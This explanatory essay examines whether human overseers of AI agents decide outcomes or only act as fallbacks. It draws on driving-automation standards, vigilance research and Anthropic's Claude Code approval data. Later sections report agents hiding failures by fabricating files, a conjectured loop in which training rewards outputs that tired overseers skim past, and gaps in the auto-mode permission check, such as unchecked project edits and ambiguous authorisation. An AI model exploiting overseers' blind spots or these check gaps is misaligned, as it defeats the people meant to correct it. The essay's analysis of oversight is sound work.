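# Keeping human overseers of AI as decision-makers rather than fallback operators

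## What separates a decision-maker from a fallback operator

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps, without a person specifying each one. Most current agents run on a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. Besides producing answers as a chatbot does, an agent looks things up, operates other software and changes records.

Suppose an online retailer uses an agent to handle refunds and account changes. A customer writes that they were charged twice. The agent reads the message, finds the order, checks it against the refund policy, returns the money through the payment system and records the refund on the account. Another customer asks to change the email address on an account. The agent can do this in a few seconds, but thieves also take over accounts this way.

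Mistakes here cost money, so the retailer wants human oversight. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) describes oversight as a deliberate and often explicitly assigned activity in which people monitor what an AI system does and produces, and intervene when they need to reduce a risk. An overseer is a person assigned to do this. Testing the agent before launch does not remove the need for oversight. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that developers build agents to be flexible, so nobody can list every sequence of actions and every failure in advance, and some checking has to happen while the agent runs.

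The retailer does not want staff to read every refund, though, so it lets the agent pay refunds of up to €200 alone and has it pass larger ones to a person. Passing a case to a person for decision is called escalation, and the €200 limit is an escalation threshold, the level of risk or uncertainty at which a case goes to a person. The escalation pathway covers who receives the case, what information and powers they have, when they must answer, and what the agent does in the meantime. At this retailer, a €900 refund might go with its order history to a member of the payments team, who has four hours to answer while the agent holds the money.

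Overseers at the end of that pathway can have the same job title but do very different work. A decision-maker is an overseer who has the information, time, skill and authority to change an outcome, and whose judgement regularly does so. At the retailer, this person opens the €900 case, reads the customer's history, and can pay all or part of the €900, refuse, or ring the customer. A fallback operator is an overseer who has little to do until the system fails or needs a signature, and must then act at once. This person sees a one-line summary, an Approve button and a queue.

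### Where the word "fallback" comes from

SAE International's *J3016* (2021), the engineering standard that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5, defines "fallback" as the response when the automation fails or the car leaves the conditions the system was designed for. Either a person takes over the driving, or the person or the system brings the car to a stable stop, which the standard calls a "minimal risk condition".

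At Level 2 of SAE International's driving automation scale, the car steers and controls its speed while the driver watches the road and supervises throughout. At Level 3, the system does all the driving within its limits, and the person behind the wheel becomes a "fallback-ready user". SAE requires this user to be qualified and able to drive, and "receptive" to the automated driving system's requests to intervene and to evident vehicle failures. From Level 4 upwards, the system performs its own fallback, and the people on board are passengers.

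Being receptive demands much less than watching. SAE International compares it to noticing a fire alarm, which people can do without monitoring the alarm. A Level 3 user should feel the car pull to one side when a front tyre bursts and take over, but isn't expected to notice if the glass drops out of a side mirror. After a request to intervene, the system can keep driving for at least several seconds. In roughly that time, a person who had no duty to watch the road has to understand the situation and start driving.

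This wording dates from April 2021 and is still in use. FAME's *DDT fallback-ready user* (2025), an entry in a European glossary of automated driving, repeats it. BSI's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), the British catalogue entry for the international edition, lists that edition as current but under review. The word "fallback" also appears in writing on AI in general. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) gives a practical reason for oversight, which is that people can serve "as a fallback when AI systems malfunction or fail".

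J3016 also defines a quite different role, the remote assistant, who is a person elsewhere giving information or advice to a driverless vehicle when it meets a situation it cannot manage. In one of SAE International's examples, a car stops for an object in its lane that seems too large to drive over. The assistant looks through the car's cameras, sees that the object is an empty bag and tells the car to proceed. In another, the assistant draws a new path around unannounced roadworks. The car still does all of the driving, and a person who steers or brakes from a distance counts as a remote driver instead. A fallback-ready user has to take over all of the driving at the worst moment, whereas a remote assistant has to answer one question while the car is stopped or continuing safely.

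### Gates, switches and timing

People often describe overseers as "in the loop" or "on the loop". In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) find these phrases too vague to design with and replace them with the causal question of whether the process would produce an output if the overseer did nothing.

If the process cannot finish without the person, the person's role is constitutive, and Baum and Laux compare the person to a gate. The €900 refund, for example, waits until somebody approves it. If the process would finish anyway, but the person can prevent, change or override the result, the role is corrective, and the person is a switch. The retailer could build this version by having the agent pay the €900 after thirty minutes unless somebody objects. The two designs look almost the same on screen, but when nobody is there to review the refund, the first keeps the customer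 waiting while the second pays out the money.

Corrective oversight also varies in its timing. In simultaneous oversight (Baum and Laux write "synchronous"), a person can step in before a particular output takes effect. This includes a team that checks a day's refunds in one batch before any money moves, however long after the agent's decisions the check happens. After-the-fact oversight works on logs and audits, so it comes too late for the refund under review and can only improve later ones. In advance oversight, a person sets limits on what the agent may do, such as the €200 cap, and revises them in light of what the agent does. Baum and Laux treat a limit that nobody can revisit while the system is in use as part of the design rather than as oversight.

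One person can hold several of these positions at once. In one example, the driver of an automated car must confirm each lane change (a gate) and may override the choice of route (a switch). Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to intervene, though the driver may be able to adjust its sensitivity beforehand.

Baum and Laux also argue that oversight, strictly speaking, is always corrective, because a person the process needs in order to run is part of what should be overseen. They offer this as a proposal about concepts. In ordinary use, a payments clerk who must approve refunds is also an overseer, and may be a good one. The taxonomy does establish that a person's place in the process determines very little about the quality of their judgement, since some people whose approval is required are attentive and some people posted at an off switch are not.

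### Four conditions and a test

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and derive four conditions a person must meet to achieve it.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work, or the chance to raise objections in a workplace that ignores them by default. Epistemic access means knowing enough, though not everything, about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it. Self-control means that the person can choose a course of action and follow it through. Exhaustion can destroy self-control, and so can dull work. If watching a fleet of automated vehicles is so dull that any normal person's mind would wander,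 the person is not to blame when oversight fails. Fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A reviewer who must file a report after every override, but not after an approval, has a reason to approve even when an override would reduce the risk.

Sterz and colleagues treat the first three conditions as sufficient for moral responsibility, so they describe an effective overseer as a morally responsible one with fitting intentions. In a relevant experiment, reported in *Don't blame me* (2026), participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and less causally connected to a drone crash, than participants who had one. This suggests that overseers notice when they have no meaningful choice, but the finding concerns feelings and doesn't show that the participants with a choice oversaw the drone any better.

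The four conditions describe a person who could make a difference. A decision-maker also regularly makes one, so a usable test needs a fifth question:

1. Can the person change the outcome, or the rule that produces it, and does the change stick?
2. Does the person have the information, skill and time to recognise a wrong output?
3. Could an ordinary person stay attentive in this job for a whole shift?
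4. Is the person free to object without being worse off for it?
5. Does the person's judgement regularly alter what happens?

If the answer to any of the first four questions is "no", that suggests the overseer is a fallback operator or only a spectator, and it shows what needs fixing. The fifth question is harder to answer.

A clerk who must approve every output before it takes effect has full formal power. But a clerk who clears 600 refunds in an eight-hour day has 48 seconds for each, which is too little time to open an order history and think about it. The answer to the second question is no, and the answer to the third is probably no too. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues hold that routine approval provides no oversight at all.

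A driver watching a Level 2 automated car can see the road, knows how to drive and can switch the system off immediately, so on paper the driver is a decision-maker. But attention fades when the automation rarely fails, and a driver who has stopped paying attention is a fallback operator, whatever the manual requires. SAE International assigns roles by the system's design and the instructions to the user, regardless of how well the user performs, so a person can hold the role of supervising driver without supervising. At Level 3, the user is a fallback operator by design.

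A remote assistant who identifies an empty bag for a self-driving car has a clear question, camera images, and an answer that changes what the car does. That makes the assistant a decision-maker on that question, but not for the driving as a whole, which the assistant has no part in until the car sends a request. In AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving*, safety researcher Philip Koopman says the danger is a car that should call for help but drives on because it doesn't detect that it needs any. The assistant's skill can't help in that case, because no request arrives.

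A manager who sets the agent's €200 cap beforehand has plenty of time to decide, and the decision affects thousands of refunds. If the manager reads the logs each month and changes the cap when losses rise, the answer to all five questions can be "yes". But the manager cannot protect a customer whose account the agent handed to a thief this morning.

The test therefore gives unclear answers for at least two reasons. First, the remote assistant and the manager make some decisions and have no part in others, so an organisation has to specify which decision it is asking about before it can apply the test. Second, Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a continuum and leave open how much is enough in a given setting, so 48 seconds may be ample for a €5 refund and far too short for a change of bank details.

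A third difficulty lies in the fifth question itself. A careful reviewer whose agent almost never errs will change almost nothing, even though they would have changed a bad output had one come. From outside, they look the same as a reviewer who is asleep. Baum and Laux discuss such watchful non-intervention, which is a large part of good oversight even though it makes no causal difference to the particular output when the process does not need the person's approval.

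### Hits, misses, false alarms and the override rate

A person's review of an output has four possible results. Stopping or correcting a wrong output is a hit, and letting it through is a miss. Stopping or changing a right output is a false alarm, and letting it through is a correct approval. The override rate is the share of all outputs that the reviewer stops or changes, so it counts hits and false alarms together. It appeals to organisations because they can calculate it directly from their records.

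The invented figures below show four reviewers at the retailer, each with 100 refunds.

| Agent and reviewer | Wrong outputs | Hits | Misses | False alarms | Correct approvals | Override rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable agent, attentive reviewer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 98 | 2% |
| Unreliable agent, inattentive reviewer | 20 | 2 | 18 | 0 | 80 | 2% |
| Reliable agent, reviewer who stops the wrong cases | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 96 | 2% |
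| Reliable agent, overly suspicious reviewer | 2 | 2 | 0 | 18 | 80 | 20% |

Three of the four reviewers have an override rate of 2%. One of them caught every error, one let 18 bad refunds through, and one caught no errors and wrongly refused two customers. A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell them apart, and will be tempted to conclude that the agent is good.

The arithmetic explains why. Let *p* be the share of outputs that are wrong, *h* the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches, and *f* the share of right outputs that the reviewer wrongly stops. Then:

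override rate = *p* × *h* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Only one of the four numbers is known. If a reliable agent errs in 2% of cases and an attentive reviewer catches every error, the reviewer catches an error in 2% of cases (0.02 × 1). The result is also 2% if an unreliable agent errs in 20% of cases and an inattentive reviewer catches 10% of those errors (0.20 × 0.10).

A high override rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is deciding well either. The suspicious reviewer overrides ten times as often as the attentive one and catches no more errors. Sterz and colleagues note that people override accurate outputs when they trust the system too little or themselves too much, and that some people in badly designed jobs do it on purpose to feel needed. A manager who sets a target for overrides will get more of them, but not necessarily better decisions.

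To tell the two cases apart, the retailer has to find out which outputs were wrong without relying on the reviewer. It can have a second person recheck a random sample of approved refunds. That person should find three or four bad refunds among 20 approved by the inattentive reviewer, and none among 20 approved by the attentive one. Or the retailer can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes slipped in among the real cases. If it plants 20 bad refunds, then at the catch rates in the table the attentive reviewer would stop all of them and the inattentive one would stop two.

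## Why people disengage when automation rarely fails

A payments clerk can start out checking every refund carefully and stop after weeks in which all of them were right. Psychologists described this problem long before AI agents existed, and many accounts of it still begin with a short paper about industrial plants.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines process plants and aircraft where computers had taken over much of the routine control. Its "ironies" are outcomes directly opposite to those people expected. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them with automation, but still leave them the tasks the designers couldn't work out how to automate. The operator then has to monitor the automation and, when it fails, take over or call someone more experienced.

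The argument that such a person will fail has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A system that is nearly always right gives people little reason to check it.
2. People who seldom act lose track of the situation.
3. People are more likely to miss an error when errors are rare.
4. So the person is least ready when the system most needs them.

Bainbridge made most of this case. The premise about rare errors comes from later research on visual search.

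When a person has to take over, something is usually wrong with the process, so they need more skill and a lighter workload than average. An operator who has only been watching has less skill and must spend extra effort correcting their own clumsy corrections. They may make the process swing above and below its target and be unable to tell whether a fault or their own actions are causing the swings. Bainbridge's "final irony" is that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training. These claims rest on earlier studies and industry examples rather than a new experiment, so each premise needs to be tested separately.

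### Watching a system that is usually right

Experiments by Mackworth (1950), cited by Bainbridge, showed that even highly motivated people cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Bainbridge concludes that an automatic alarm should watch for unlikely faults, which raises the question of who notices when the alarm breaks. Making the operator keep a log doesn't help much, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

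In vigilance experiments, the signal appears only briefly. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where the image stays up until the reader moves on. A refund request also stays on the clerk's screen, so the half-hour limit applies better to someone watching a live feed than to someone working through a queue.

In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had forty participants fly a simulated aircraft on a PC for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated routine checked for malfunctions, and they had to notice any that it missed. For some, the routine caught a constant share of malfunctions, either high or low. For others, the share switched between low and high every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants in the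 constant group were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions the routine missed.

This is usually called automation complacency, which means checking an automated system too little because it is usually right. But the experiment's constant condition included routines that were consistently poor, so predictability, as well as reliability, may lead people to check less. Participants caught failures very efficiently when monitoring was their only task, however reliable the routine was, but their attention went elsewhere when they also had to steer and manage fuel. A clerk who reviews refunds between phone calls is in a similar position.

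### What happened to the recruiters

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* models the premise about checking and tests it on people doing something close to their ordinary work. In the model, a recruiter must decide whether a job candidate is good, and a correct decision is worth 1. The recruiter can either make an effort, which guarantees a correct decision but subtracts *C* (between 0 and ½) from the payoff, or skip the effort and follow the AI.

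Let *P* be the probability that the candidate is good, given the AI's signal. Making the effort yields 1 − *C*. Going with the AI yields *P* or 1 − *P*, whichever is larger. The recruiter therefore makes the effort only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. If *C* is 0.2, the recruiter makes the effort only when the AI's signal leaves them between 20% and 80% sure that the candidate is good.

A more precise AI pushes *P* towards 0 or 1, so the recruiter checks fewer cases and lets through the errors in the rest. The recruiter checks everything when the AI is useless and doesn't need to check anything when it is perfect, but between these extremes, their combined accuracy can fall as the AI improves. The fall is this large partly because, in the model, effort always produces the right answer, though Dell’Acqua argues that the tension would remain under a weaker assumption.

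Dell'Acqua hired 181 freelance recruiters to judge 44 applications each for a software job, based only on mathematical ability. The data behind the applications came from an international survey of adult skills that had measured each person's ability, so every decision had a known right answer. Some recruiters had no AI. Others had an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or always, and they knew which from the instructions. The first 12 applications were practice, and the last 32 counted.

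These results are the average for recruiters without AI plus the estimated effect of each AI. The score out of 10 also reflects how confident the recruiter was.

| AI's accuracy | Correct decisions | Score out of 10 | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| About 75% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| About 85% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
| Perfect | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

The headline result is that recruiters with the worse AI did better than those with the better one. On right-or-wrong decisions, the gap is one percentage point, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about half the time (*p* = 0.52). The confidence-weighted score provides weak evidence of a difference (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the controls).

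The evidence for a difference in time is much stronger. Recruiters with the worse AI spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI, who took about as long as recruiters with no AI. The title is therefore slightly misleading in suggesting that the better AI put people to sleep. The worse AI made people look harder than they did when working alone.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, would remove the recruiters from a prediction task like this one, because they would have been right 85% of the time if they had simply followed the 85% AI, but they were right only about 74% of the time. Collins also notes that the instructions said one AI had performed "very well" and the other "well", so nobody can tell whether the accuracy figures or the wording changed behaviour. Collins doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the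 results for time and effort. The experiment is decent evidence that people check less when they expect the AI to be right, but it gives an organisation little reason to buy a worse AI.

### Losing track of the situation

According to Bainbridge, a plant operator keeps in mind the current readings as well as predictions and decisions they have already made about the process. This picture takes time to build, so operators who controlled plants by hand would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. Someone who has to take over at once has no such picture and must act on minimal information. Automation can also hide a developing problem, because a controller that keeps compensating for a drift makes the readings look normal until it can no longer compensate.

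Researchers call this state being "out of the loop". Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it with a navigation task automated by an expert system (a program built on specialists' knowledge). After the system failed, slower decisions were associated with low situation awareness (a poor grasp of what was happening). How much control people had kept was a major factor. The link between awareness and speed is a correlation, but the premise predicts it.

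Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, distinguish disengagement from automation bias and skill loss. An expert who has not followed the current situation may still have all their skill, but needs time to catch up. Automation bias means following an automated system's advice, or missing what it fails to flag, when other evidence shows it is wrong. A reviewer who defers to the AI in this way may know exactly what is going on. A reviewer whose skill has faded won't recover it by reading the case file.

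Overseers lose track more easily with some AI agents than with others. Each refund at the retailer is a separate case, and a clerk can get most of what they need from its history. A programmer who takes over from a coding agent halfway through a long task has much more to reconstruct. Mitchell and colleagues cite interviews describing developers who had become "cognitively distant from the code they must review" and struggled to find and fix even simple problems.

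### Missing what seldom appears

In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner reported that people searching images in a laboratory missed targets more often when targets were rare. Untrained observers can miss 40% or more of targets when targets appear in 10% of images or fewer, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The usual explanation is that people demand more evidence before they report a target, so hits and false alarms both fall, and that they give up searching sooner when they have found nothing (Cox, 2026, *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*).

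Experts show the effect too. In *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe report testing specialist mammogram readers in two settings. The readers missed 30% of cancers in their normal clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common. Harder cases can't explain the difference, because the cancers were the same in both settings.

For extremely rare targets, the effect can be much larger. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, used data from millions of searches in a game where players look for illegal items. Players' detection rate was 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% for items that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. This matters for agents because an agent that errs in 2%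 of cases may make any particular kind of error far less often.

Some studies suggest that rarity does not always make people miss more targets. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* that many misses were hasty responses, which people corrected when they could change their last answer. In a lesion-finding task described in *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading*, rarity did not increase misses even among novices, possibly because the task was fairly easy.

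Haste is probably not the whole explanation. Wolfe and colleagues tried several remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that only inserting bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked. That remedy also raised false alarms.

All of this research concerns looking for things in pictures. Spotting a bad refund or a flawed plan also takes reading and reasoning, so the percentages can't be assumed to apply. The effect is probably in the same direction, since a clerk who has learned that refunds are usually fine has the same reasons to stop looking early.

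### Handing the task back

In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested whether long exposure to automation makes people permanently poor monitors or whether a short period of manual work can improve their monitoring. Participants completed three 30-minute sessions in a flight simulation. They steered and managed fuel while an automated system handled the engine readings, and they had to notice when it failed.

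In the middle of the second session, one group did the engine task manually for ten minutes, then returned it to automation. In a second group, only participants who had been monitoring poorly did this, and the control groups never did. Everyone detected few failures during the first 40 minutes of automation. Once the task was automated again, the first two groups detected significantly more failures than before.

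So the same people, with the same automation, monitored better after a change in who did what. This suggests that disengagement depends on how work is divided and is not simply a fixed human weakness. Bainbridge had similarly proposed that operators take hands-on control for a short period in each shift. But the experiment followed people for at most another 40 minutes, so it doesn't show how long the benefit lasts or how often an organisation would have to repeat the exercise.

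Not every study of this kind finds a benefit. *The effect of level of automation and adaptive automation on performance*, a dissertation with 30 participants, varied the share of time people worked manually from none to all. This had little effect on situation awareness or performance in the main task, although it did change workload and performance on a secondary task of watching a gauge. How much the automation did while it was on mattered more. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission notes that the literature describes adaptive automation, which shifts work between people and machines as conditions change, as a promising remedy for complacency and lost awareness. That description seems about right, because handing a task back can restore attention to it, but an organisation should not assume that every rotation between manual and automated work will do so.

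### Whether overseeing AI agents degrades the overseer

The experiments so far involve people whom automation has left with too little to do, but Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent also wears people down by giving them too much to do. The overseer is often the user, who is trying to get their own work done while judging whether each step is accurate and safe. The agent produces plans, reasoning, tool calls and results faster than anyone can read them. It also keeps sending approval prompts, which require a person to allow or refuse an action before the agent takes it. Users of coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code can stop paying close attention to what they approve, which is known as approval fatigue.

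From this, and from research on declining critical thinking and skill, Mitchell and colleagues draw their central claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". They then propose that the damage could feed back into the AI:

1. A tired overseer approves a plan quickly because it reads well.
2. The developer uses approvals as a sign of success when training or evaluating the agent.
3. Training favours whatever wins approval, such as confident summaries, fewer interruptions and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim.
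4. Those outputs make the next overseer less likely to think.

This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever the approval a developer measures diverges from what the developer wants, which is a correct action that somebody has examined. AI researchers call the general problem reward hacking, where a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted.

There is good evidence that people approve carelessly. Besides the experiments on complacency, Mitchell and colleagues cite experienced developers who trusted an agent's plan to match what it would do, and who assumed that code was correct because it passed its unit tests (small automatic checks of its parts). There is also evidence that outputs can please people while weakening their judgement, and language models are commonly trained on human feedback. Sycophantic chatbots validate users more often than human judges do, and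 users prefer and trust them more. These chatbot findings come from conversations, not from people approving an agent's actions.

The full feedback loop is conjecture. Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential" and report no case in which tired approvals changed an agent and the changed agent then made its overseers more careless. They suggest looking for one by tracking whether an agent's outputs become more confident or easier to skim as its users show signs of fatigue. Mitchell and colleagues also see developers' move towards training on feedback from other AI systems as a further weakening of human correction. But this move would weaken the loop too, since tired human approvals would count for less.

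Agents might also learn which failures people overlook. Researchers have shown agents hiding failures by fabricating files or replacing sources they could not reach. Mitchell and colleagues raise the further possibility that an agent would predict a particular overseer's blind spots and plan around them, but they present this as a risk rather than a finding.

The word "degrades" also covers two different claims, that attention falls and that skill is lost for good. Attention can fall within 20 minutes and, judging by the 1996 experiment, recover after ten minutes of manual work. The closest evidence for lasting loss of skill comes from medicine and aviation. Mitchell and colleagues also mention initial evidence that people who write essays with a language model show reduced brain connectivity, but writing an essay is a different task from overseeing an agent, and a change in connectivity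 during a task doesn't show that a skill has been lost.

### People will adapt

One objection that Mitchell and colleagues answer is that the effects are modest and will fade as people get used to agents, just as people learned how far to trust search engines and autocomplete. They reply that authorising actions in a plan an agent is already carrying out takes much more mental effort than evaluating search results. They add that reports of flagging attention are accumulating, and that agents are changing faster than people can adjust to them.

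The reports are weak evidence, since people who are coping well have less reason to write about it, and laboratory sessions of an hour or two can't rule out adaptation over several years. But Gan and Gan cite a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey which found that automation bias affects experts too, and that training and instructions had not prevented it. People who check less when a system seems reliable have also already adapted, and in most of life this is a sensible way to use attention. More experience with a dependable agent could lead them to check even less. Experience would help only if people learned which cases deserve attention, and they can't learn that if nobody tells them which approvals were wrong.

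### Better tools will be enough

Mitchell and colleagues partly agree with another objection, that overseers only need better tools, such as clearer explanations, reasoning traces and logs. Several of their own proposals are tools. But they reply that explanations only help a person who has the energy and skill to assess them, that people seldom read them closely, and that a wrong explanation can increase misplaced trust. An interface also can't make up for a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't understand the work.

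This reply is convincing for tools that only display more information. Bainbridge made the same point in 1983, observing that control room operators won't watch a display if the computer is very unlikely to fail. Tools that find errors by themselves are a harder case, because they do catch more of them.

Gan and Gan model an organisation that relies on an automated checker and decides how much practice to give its staff. In one numerical illustration, staff and checker together catch 99.3% of errors with the best checker and 86.8% with the worst. But the organisation with the best checker has little reason to provide practice, so it stops. When the checker first fails, that organisation's staff catch 21.5% of errors, against 75.0% at an organisation with a less informative checker. The gap shrinks to 6 percentage points within ten periods because retraining starts at once. These numbers come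 from chosen assumptions, not a real workplace, but they show that a better tool can leave an organisation less prepared for the tool's failure even when everyone behaves rationally.

### Alignment will remove the need

The most ambitious objection is that alignment, the effort to make AI systems reliably do what people intend, will make watchful overseers unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues reply that this assumes advances nobody has demonstrated, while safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now. They also argue that a flexible agent serving people with conflicting needs will always fail somebody. If developers align agents by training them on people's preferences, some of those preferences will come from people who are tired or flattered. Developers would therefore need to check approvals against an independent measure of how well people are overseeing.

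The reply is right that oversight is still necessary today, but it understates the strength of the objection. Suppose the retailer's agent makes 200 errors in 10,000 refunds and an attentive clerk catches 90% of them, so 20 get through. A better agent makes 10 errors in the same number of refunds, and the clerk, who has almost stopped looking, catches three, so seven get through. Customers are better off even though the clerk catches a much smaller share of the errors. Nothing in the evidence on disengagement shows that making a system more reliable usually increases overall harm.

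The comparison changes if one of the seven errors gives a thief access to an account and the original 20 were all small overpayments. The comparison also depends on the retailer knowing that the new agent makes only 10 errors, and the retailer cannot learn that from a clerk who has stopped checking.

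## Approving single actions compared with deciding on plans

Asking for more approvals won't make a clerk who has stopped checking start again, but the retailer can change what it asks the clerk to decide. The best data on this choice come from coding agents, which can ask for approval before a single action, such as running a command, or before the work begins, when the agent has written a plan but changed nothing.

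Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for writing and changing software, can ask the user to approve single actions or a plan. *Permission modes*, a page of the product's documentation, describes a Manual mode that shows an approval prompt before most actions that edit files, run commands or use the network. In plan mode, the agent reads the code and writes a proposal, which the user approves or sends back with changes.

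### What users approve and reject

Users approve 97% of approval prompts in Claude Code but reject 39% of plans, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Like an override rate, the approval rate doesn't measure how carefully users check. Anthropic thinks most of the prompts were for safe, routine commands, but suspects that many users click without reading.

Users' settings support that suspicion. About 62% of users had at some point turned off all prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the computer's operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions started with the prompts off.

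Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to see whether people catch a dangerous command. The testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Partway through each session, Anthropic changed the text of one approval prompt to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran, whatever the tester answered. Anthropic then compared the testers' answers with those of auto mode, in which an automated check replaces most of the prompts.

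| | Check blocked | Check allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers blocked 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the check blocked 89%. Having the same testers review the 116 commands that the check allowed would have added very little, since they stopped only six of them.

Testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed about the same. The drop is probably due to approval fatigue. But each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been people who click faster. Even early in a session, before they had much time to tire, testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so showing people fewer commands would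 not be enough to make them judge commands well.

### The comparison of real sessions

Anthropic also examined real sessions from May to June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review, all from accounts that had opted in to data use. An AI model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured how severe the harm was, with 7 meaning damage to a live system, such as deleting rows from a production database. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action.

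Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of severity 7 or above that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of the flagged auto mode sessions. The gap held at every severity level Anthropic tested.

These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't measure the risk of using either mode. If the pipeline flagged 100 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 300 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions, the same percentages would give about six seriously harmful sessions per 100,000 in manual mode and seven in auto mode, and auto mode's advantage would disappear. Anthropic doesn't give the real flagging rates. Users also chose their own mode, and Anthropic recommends manual review for high-stakes changes to live systems, so manual sessions may include more work where a mistake does serious damage.

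### How auto mode became the default

Claude Code's auto mode passes most approval decisions to a second AI model. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the version launched in March 2026. Reading and searching files skipped the check because they change nothing, and edits inside the project folder skipped it because programmers can review and undo them later. For everything else, the second model received the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's own explanations, so those explanations could not lead it to approve a bad action. When the check blocked an action, the agent looked for a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the manual approval prompts returned.

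Auto mode was released in preview on 24 March and generally on 10 July, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). On 14 August, Anthropic began making it the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. In October, it announced that most of its other Claude apps would follow. By 12 November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Unattended runs still start in Manual mode, as do sessions in organisations that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Anthropic still warns that auto mode doesn't guarantee safety and shouldn't replace review of sensitive operations.

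### The argument for automated checks

The argument for replacing approval prompts runs like this:

1. People approve nearly every prompt and miss most of the dangerous commands among them.
2. An automated check blocks far more of the same commands and doesn't tire.
3. Frequent prompts lead people to switch prompts off, which can leave no check at all.
4. So organisations should replace most approval prompts with an automated check.

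The testers are weaker evidence for the first premise than a group of that size would usually be. They were in an unfamiliar environment with nothing of their own at stake, and someone who would protect their employer's database may care much less about a practice one. Knowing they were being evaluated could have made them more careful, or led them to assume that the organisers had made everything safe. Real users' settings suggest that careless approval also happens outside the laboratory, but the 13.6% rate can't be assumed to hold for programmers working on their own code.

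The second premise depends on a comparison that the developer ran on its own product, which counted hits but not false alarms, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Anthropic did measure false alarms in its March tests, where the check blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions. But the check also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the check had correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly treated something the user said as permission for it. A user who says "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) hasn't necessarily agreed to overwrite the project's history.

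Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, stress-tested this weakness in the spring. They gave Claude Code deliberately ambiguous tasks, such as cancelling "my stale job" when jobs with similar names belonged to other people, and most of the unsafe actions got through. Some got through because the agent edited a file that recorded the jobs, and the check did not cover edits inside the project. Ji and colleagues say their results are not comparable with figures from ordinary use, because they chose cases near the boundary of what the user had authorised. Anthropic has since revised the check and moved it to a newer model. No one seems to have published a retest of the later versions on these tasks.

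The later check has had some outside testing. Apollo Research, an AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. The check missed 12% of those attacks at first, and 7% after Anthropic revised it. Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a blog post about Anthropic's article, agrees that asking people to click "OK" every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour, but points out that 11% of the planted commands still got past the check. Willison also wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about malicious instructions hidden in what an agent reads, and prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, which would leave both the check and the person with less to catch.

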